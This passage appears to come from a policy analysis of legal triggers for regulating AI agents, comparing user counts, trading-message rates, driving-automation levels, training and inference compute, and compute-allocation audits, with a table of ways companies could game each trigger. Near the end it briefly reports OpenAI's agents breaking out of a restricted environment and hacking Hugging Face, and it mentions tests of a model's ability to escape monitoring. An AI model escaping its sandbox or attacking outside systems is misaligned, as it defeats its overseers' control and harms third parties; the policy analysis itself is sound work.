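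Such choices can decide whether a service near the threshold is designated. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, the social network Reddit and the games platform Roblox. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives their average monthly users as 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. An overcount of 4% would have been enough to bring Roblox in by mistake. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the companies declared these figures themselves. Self-declaration makes a dispute less likely, since a company can hardly contest its own number, but it would not reveal a company that had declared too few users.

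ChatGPT's designation was slow even though its user count was far above the threshold. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), it had declared about 120 million users in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to finish by the end of March. The decision took five months longer, and the duties apply only from around the turn of the year. The case was difficult partly because ChatGPT is not strictly a search engine and no AI chatbot had come under this regime before. A threshold for agents could face similar delays, because a regulator would first have to decide that a product was an agent.

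### Zalando and the burden of proof

The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation in court. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part of the business is an "online platform" under the law. Zalando had reported more than 83 million monthly users for the whole site, well above the threshold. It argued that only about 30 million of them should count, which would have put it well below the threshold. It based that estimate on the outside sellers' share of sales.

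In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission. Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission could treat all of them as having done so. The court also rejected the complaint that the counting rules were too vague to be lawful. Zalando said it would appeal.

The ruling suggests a good rule for agents. If a company can't separate its agents from its other automated programs, or its active agents from idle ones, a regulator could count them all. Companies with poor logs would then have higher totals and a reason to keep better logs. Without such a rule, a company would benefit from not knowing how many subagents it runs.

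A second ruling, a week later, shows that the counting method also needs a firm legal basis. Meta and TikTok had challenged their annual supervision fees, which depend partly on their numbers of users. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct this. If regulators defined "one agent" in informal guidance, courts might annul their decisions for a similar reason.

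Platform rules are a limited guide to regulating agents, because people are a much more stable unit to count. Software can't merge two shoppers into one, and a shop that turned customers away to stay under 45 million would lose sales. A company, however, can lower its agent count at almost no cost by rearranging the agents' work. The Zalando rule would penalise missing records, but it wouldn't affect a company that rearranges the work and keeps perfect records.

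### Two messages a second

Financial regulators had to decide what to count when computer programs took over much of the trading in shares. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines high-frequency trading by three conditions, and a firm must meet all of them:

1. Its equipment is set up to minimise delay, for example by placing its computers next to the exchange's.
2. Its system starts, sends or carries out orders without a person's involvement in each one.
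3. It sends messages at a high rate during the day. A message is an order, a quote or a cancellation.

The Commission adopted a regulation in 2016 that sets numerical thresholds for the third condition. A rate is high if it averages at least 2 messages a second in any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least 4 a second across all instruments on a trading venue. The calculation includes only instruments with a liquid market. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, those rates come to 61,200 and 122,400 messages.

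The regulation's preamble justifies fixed message rates on the ground that they let both firms and authorities assess a firm's trading with legal certainty. A count of algorithms would offer much less certainty, because a firm that uses one program to trade 500 shares could send the same messages as a firm that uses 500 copies of that program to trade one share each. The exchange also receives every message, so both it and the firm have a record. Exchanges must give firms monthly estimates of their message rates on request.

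The law also requires firms to mark their orders so that an exchange can tell which algorithm produced each one and who was responsible for it. An investigator can then trace a strange burst of orders to its source. As with the Estonian agent code, the identifier helps investigators find whoever is responsible, while a separate measure shows how much activity there is.

Some firms that trade with their own money normally need no licence under MiFID II, but they lose that exemption if they use high-frequency techniques. They must also keep records of every order, including cancelled ones, in the sequence they were sent. This makes MiFID II the closest of these laws to a deployment gate. It combines a count of actions with tests of autonomy and equipment, so a busy human trader or a slow automatic program would not meet all three conditions.

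It still has gaps. Averaging over the day hides bursts, so a firm that sent 50,000 messages in one minute and none for the rest of the day would average only 1.6 a second. The thresholds also apply to each venue separately, so a firm that sent 3 messages a second to each of five exchanges, spread over many shares, would send 15 a second in total without reaching either threshold.

The closest equivalent to an exchange message for agents is the tool call. The firm with 40 employees makes 12,000 tool calls in eight hours, or about 0.4 a second, however it divides the work among subagents. But tool calls vary far more in their consequences than messages do, and no single organisation sees them all.

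A message rate could work where one organisation sees all the relevant traffic. A payment network could count the payments that agents start without a person's approval, and a tax authority could count the returns that agents file. Each trigger would cover only one kind of action and would depend on agents identifying themselves, but the regulator would not have to decide how many agents had been at work.

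### Tesla's level 2

Driving automation is the best-known area where the law depends on a level. The levels that matter legally are in the middle of the scale. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted.

California's rules on testing autonomous vehicles apply to vehicles at level 3 and above. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test these vehicles on public roads. It must report collisions within ten days and, under the rules in force at the time, report each year how often its system disengaged and a person took over.

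In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of software that could steer through city streets, stop at traffic lights and make turns. The company sold it as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". In letters to the DMV that autumn and winter, Tesla's lawyers classified the software as level 2, because the driver had to supervise it constantly, and said they expected the finished version to stay at that level. The DMV accepted this at the time, so the testing rules did not apply.

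Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2020, while Waymo, which classified its cars as level 4, reported about 629,000. In February 2023, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, had Tesla recall its driving software, which was then in almost 363,000 vehicles in the United States. California's reporting rules therefore covered a few companies' trained test drivers but not a much larger group of ordinary Tesla customers.

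Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, a level is assigned rather than measured and reflects what the maker designed the system to do, so an inspector could not have determined the level of Tesla's software by testing a car. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, argued that this counted against Tesla, because if the company meant the software to drive without supervision one day, it was a level 4 prototype and Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers. The same argument could arise over an agent whose developer has people approve its actions during a trial but plans to remove them later.

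Regulators have since worked around the level more than they have changed it:

- In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve level 2 systems as well as those at levels 3 to 5. It relaxed the order in 2025 but kept level 2 within it.
- In January 2022, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its view, citing new software, videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations.
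- Since 2023, California has banned makers from naming or advertising a partly automated system in a way that would lead people to think it drives itself.
- In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled customers. Tesla avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars by changing how it described the system.

None of these measures changed the level 3 threshold in the testing rules. The federal order is the most useful model for agents, because a crash triggers the duty to report regardless of the level the maker chose. A similar rule could require companies to report serious incidents with any agent, including one set to require approval for every action.

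Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government, not the manufacturer, decides whether a vehicle counts as self-driving. It authorises a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and the Act does not use the SAE levels for this. Soder and colleagues explain that the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself, and that the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. A company that wants to call its car self-driving must accept that responsibility, so it can't easily advertise high autonomy while claiming low autonomy to the regulator.

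Cars are in some ways an easier case than agents. A car has one task and one maker, and its owner can't normally turn a level 2 system into a level 4 one by changing a setting. The British test also depends on a long-established idea of safe and legal driving, which has no equivalent for an agent that might both book a coach and edit a payroll.

In another way, agents are easier to regulate than cars. A car at 70 miles an hour can't stop and wait for permission, so the driver of a level 2 car has to notice a mistake and react within seconds. An agent can wait all night for approval before it sends a payment. Developers can therefore build a rule that requires approval for certain actions into the orchestration code, and an inspector can check the logs to see whether the agent waited.

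## Training compute as the rival trigger, and how each trigger can be gamed

Most of the figures in those laws describe a product already in use, and they usually come from the company that sells it. By contrast, a developer decides roughly how much training compute to use before training begins, and the total stays the same when a customer turns off an approval setting or starts another thousand agents. Training compute is therefore the main rival to agent counts and autonomy levels, although it measures neither.

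### How a compute threshold works

A developer can work out training compute from the model's design or from its computers. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for every parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) and every token of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training compute can also be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. An inspector with both sets of records can check one result against the other. A run of that size is also hard to hide, because the chips need a large building and about as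 much electricity as a small town.

In an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI adds that training compute is comparable across organisations. The most advanced capabilities will also probably keep appearing in the models with the largest compute budgets.

California's law, SB 53, adds up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the California Department of Technology. Anyone who starts training a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The National Law Review explains that large developers have the most demanding duties, but every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier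 model.

Lawmakers narrowed this trigger during drafting. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly says that, among other changes, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. Changing the threshold now takes a new law. In its reviews, the department has to consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three criteria.

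New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would apply to any organisation that had spent at least $100 million over the previous year, if at least $5 million of it went on one model.

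### Too many models above the line, and strong ones below it

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of full-time work for one person. At that rate, a regulator would need almost 90 years of one person's time to assess 165 models.

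Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the industry. If a rule covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year. That number is manageable, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the rule would cover its model, because a rival might finish a larger one first. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

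A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss high-performing models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's December 2026 statement that most Claude models released that year used less compute than that, including some that set new performance records. A passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that many used "considerably less". The totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by omitting those stages. A reply to that post points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

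Anthropic had expected its models to grow faster. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025).

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above its compute threshold, so it would not require one for most of the Claude models released in 2026. A single larger model could still make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of the models that California's does not.

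Better algorithms explain much of the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover that capability but raise it to avoid reviewing hundreds of ordinary models, so no fixed threshold can meet both goals.

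A model's training total can also leave out most of a company's activity. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips described above takes about 70 million chip-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost roughly $210 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things like failed experiments, other models, customers' requests and the company's own agents.

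### Training that the total leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI argues that newer methods have made it a less reliable guide. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning and more computing time for each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%.

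California's SB 53 would count that extra training, so a developer gains nothing under it by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, unless each operation improves the model more there. Other methods can keep compute out of the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and regulators typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, though, and a modern student might need a much larger share of its teacher's compute.

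Developers also use models to write training data and to score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. Writing the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget. The EU counts compute used to write training data, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI found that the rules left out the compute for the reward models that score answers. The rules also leave out tools, although the model in Claude Code can do much more with the orchestration code than without it.

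Pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed for common limits, misses some of the same gains. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss may also be easier to manipulate than compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a high loss on ordinary text. Kaplan warns that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks.

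### How many agents the computers can run

Inference compute is closer to the number of agents than training compute is, because every agent needs computing capacity to produce text. The largest number that can write at the same moment is:

agents writing at once = tokens per second from the whole fleet ÷ tokens per second for each agent

A fleet of chips that produces 10 million tokens a second can run 200,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each, or 80,000 agents at 125 tokens a second each. The smaller number of faster agents may do as much work in total, so a falling agent count would not mean that the company was doing less.

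The 25,000 chips from the training example could form such a fleet. Together they perform 10¹⁹ useful operations a second during training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter to write each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The chips would therefore produce 50 million tokens a second if they ran as efficiently as in training. Writing text is less efficient, and at a fifth of that efficiency they would produce 10 million. A company that finished a 116-day training run could use the same chips to run 200,000 agents the next day.

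The estimate depends on more than the speed of each agent. If agents spend only 40% of their running time writing and the rest waiting for tools, the fleet could support 500,000 agents at the slower speed. Halving the model's size would roughly double the limit again. Serving each agent faster also tends to reduce the fleet's total output, because the servers must process fewer conversations per batch. If the total fell from 10 million to 6 million tokens a second at the higher speed, the limit would be 48,000 agents rather than 80,000.

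A regulator could still use the fleet's capacity to estimate an upper bound on the number of agents before any start running. This bound is more informative when companies have little spare capacity. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference compute. But a fixed limit on capacity would soon be outdated, because the record for single-site computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

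Inspecting only the leading AI companies would also leave out most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of it. Much of the rest could run agents too, particularly with open-weight models.

### Auditing what the computers are for

A regulator could also ask what a company's computers are doing, without deciding what counts as an agent. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among different uses. They want to slow AI development by limiting the share that goes towards making models more capable, but the same records would be useful for regulating agents. Their plan has four steps:

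1. **Logging.** The company records the chip-hours that each job uses, along with details such as who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. Research jobs also carry links to any agents they start and to the agent that started them.
2. **Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. A mixture of AI and human reviewers then separates work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't, and the company estimates how much compute sits idle.
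3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classified as not improving capabilities, perhaps 30 of them.
4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the compute. Serving customers takes 19%, plus another 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. Safeguards take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

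Merging agents or dividing their work differently would barely affect these figures, because the chips would still do about the same amount of work. The links between jobs could also help an inspector find agents that other agents had started. But a percentage doesn't show total compute. If a company quadruples its chips and still spends 10% of its compute on internal agents, the published share stays the same while the agents' compute quadruples. The disclosure also doesn't measure autonomy, so it would be the same whether employees approved every action or none.

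Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but they argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had a strong incentive to mislead. That would be far more accurate than a count of agents that changes fivefold with the definition. However, the 6% figure is a prediction about a system that nobody has fully built, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

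Even a 6% error could matter near a limit. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving AI by a year if it began in January 2027. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

Classification is probably the hardest part to audit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless research by mistake than let capabilities research through. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would remove any incentive to spend compute on safety. Anthropic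 has already tried a voluntary breakdown, estimating that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026 and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. An error of six percentage points would be as large as the whole safety share.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs this kind of disclosure, including a rule that delays the internal use of a new model. Otherwise a company could follow the rule on the computers that inspectors monitor and break it on others. The same applies to a limit on agents. An inspector who had accounted for 95% of a company's chips would know that any hidden agents had to fit on the remaining 5%, or on computers the company rented elsewhere.

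### How companies could game each trigger

The table compares ways to stay below a trigger without reducing the risk that the trigger is meant to measure. Its ratings for cost and chance of detection are rough judgements, and they assume that a regulator can inspect a company's logs.

| Move | Trigger and motive | Method | Cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging agents | Agent count: to report fewer agents | One long session does in turn what several agents did at once | Low: slower work and longer contexts | Low from the count alone, better with agent-hours |
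| Splitting a fleet | Agent count or revenue: to keep each company below the line | Subsidiaries or contractors each run part of the work | Moderate: legal and administrative costs | High for subsidiaries, lower for contractors |
| Token approvals | Autonomy level: to get a lower grade | Someone approves requests without reading them | Low: staff time and some delay | Moderate: the timing of approvals may give it away |
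| Moving work in-house or abroad | Release or local use: to avoid a review | The company doesn't sell the model, or runs its agents from another country | High for a commercial product, low for internal research | Low without access to the company's computers |
| Distillation | Training compute: to keep a model below the line | A small model learns from a larger one | Low to moderate: often some loss of capability | High if one company owns both models, lower otherwise |
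| Using uncounted stages | Training compute: to lower the official total | More compute goes into reward models or generated data | Low: the model may even improve | Moderate with complete computing logs |
| Relabelling compute | Compute by use: to report less capabilities research | The company describes such research as safety or product work | Low: mostly paperwork | Moderate: auditors can sample projects, but may disagree |

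Developers also make several of these moves for ordinary engineering reasons. They distil models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run, and a programmer may prefer one long session because subagents can misunderstand their instructions. If a company's agent count falls from 12,000 to 9,000 after a 10,000-agent limit takes effect, a regulator can't assume that the company is cheating.

Merging agents has drawbacks. A single session has to hold the text of every task, so the model processes more text at each step and may reach its context limit or confuse one task with another. These problems are minor for simple jobs, but for large ones, such as searching a million files, the delay alone could make merging impractical. A limit on the number of agents would therefore be easiest to avoid for office work with short, separate tasks, and harder for work that depends on many agents running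 in parallel.

Fake approvals leave some evidence. An employee who approves 300 requests in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each, which is too little time to read an email and check a payment. A company could hide this by spreading the clicks over the day, so an inspector might also insert, say, 20 requests that a careful person should reject. If the employee approved 19 of them, the approval step would offer little protection, whatever the product's official level. This test has to be run where a wrongly approved request can't do any damage. It also wouldn't help against a company that openly chooses a low grade, as Tesla did with level 2.

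A company with 40,000 agents could stay below a 10,000-agent threshold by dividing them among five subsidiaries that each report 8,000. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by adding affiliates' revenue together, but that wording doesn't apply to compute. Contractors are harder to deal with, because a business that runs its own agents for several customers looks much like one set up to hide a single customer's fleet.

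A developer that moves work in-house may lose product revenue, but it loses little if it mainly wants agents to speed up its own research. California already requires developers to send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models. That duty depends on the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover agents that run only on models below 10²⁶ FLOP.

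Training compute has been harder to game than agent counts, because using less of it usually meant accepting a weaker model. Distillation and synthetic data have reduced that loss of capability, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer can now stay below 10²⁶ operations without trying to avoid regulation.

### Do combined triggers solve the problem?

Combining measures can make avoidance harder, but only if the law combines them in the right way. Suppose one test looks at training compute and another at the number of agents, and each misses 20% of dangerous companies and wrongly covers 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

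| Rule | Dangerous companies missed | Safe companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either test is enough | 4% | 19% |
| A company must meet both | 36% | 1% |

A rule that applies when a company crosses either threshold suits reporting, where covering a safe company burdens it little. A rule that requires both is fairer as a gate but easier to game, because a company can escape it by getting below whichever threshold is easier to avoid, usually the number of agents. SB 53's highest tier requires both large training runs and high revenue, so a developer with enormous training runs but $400 million in revenue is not a "large frontier developer".

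A regulator could instead use the measures in sequence, with compute as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. According to Radar Digital's summary, Anthropic proposes combining tests of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its role in developing new AI systems, with independent evaluators inside the companies. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to turn into a clear legal threshold, because the evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give each result.

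Anti-avoidance clauses can close some of the simpler loopholes. A law could add up the agents of all companies under common control, include the teacher model's training compute when counting a distilled model's, and treat a nominal approval as no approval. It could also apply the Zalando ruling's approach to companies that keep poor records. A broader clause might ignore any arrangement whose main purpose was to stay below the threshold. That would deter blatant schemes, but a company with a plausible engineering reason for merging its agents could spend years in court arguing about its purpose. Counting active agent-hours instead of agents would avoid much of that argument, because merging agents would barely lower the total.

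Every trigger in the table needs audits, though their value depends on the auditor's access and on how directly the records show whether the trigger has been met. Chip-hours and start times are easier to verify than whether research improves capabilities. METR had to make the harder kind of judgement when it assessed Anthropic, and it says much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but California's lawmakers removed that requirement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state still needs a stronger system for evaluating AI.

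### Rules for companies

Rules that apply to companies rather than models avoid several of these problems. Epoch AI suggests them as one alternative to measuring each model's compute. A company that spends $10 billion on compute in three months would be well above any plausible spending threshold, whether it trained one large model or twenty small ones. Neither distilling its models nor merging its agents would take it outside the law's scope. Spending also already appears in financial records that auditors routinely check. Falling compute prices would slowly weaken a threshold set in dollars, but lawmakers could adjust it more easily than they could redefine an agent.

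Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The labs would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Covering five companies keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but someone has to measure which companies are moving fastest, and a lab in fifth place might avoid the rule by delaying one release until a rival overtook it. The caps would also need the kind of classification that Dean and Larsen consider difficult.

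Covering the right company doesn't guarantee that a rule will apply when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company-based rule therefore still needs to define sensibly which events or activities trigger each duty.

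It also leaves out companies that use many agents but don't develop models. A bank could run a million agents on a rented model without training anything or spending nearly as much on compute as Anthropic. That omission may be acceptable if the concern is AI research inside a few large developers. But a regulator concerned about the effect of agents on payments, hospitals or public services would want to cover the bank, and the bank's agent-hours would be more relevant than its supplier's training compute.
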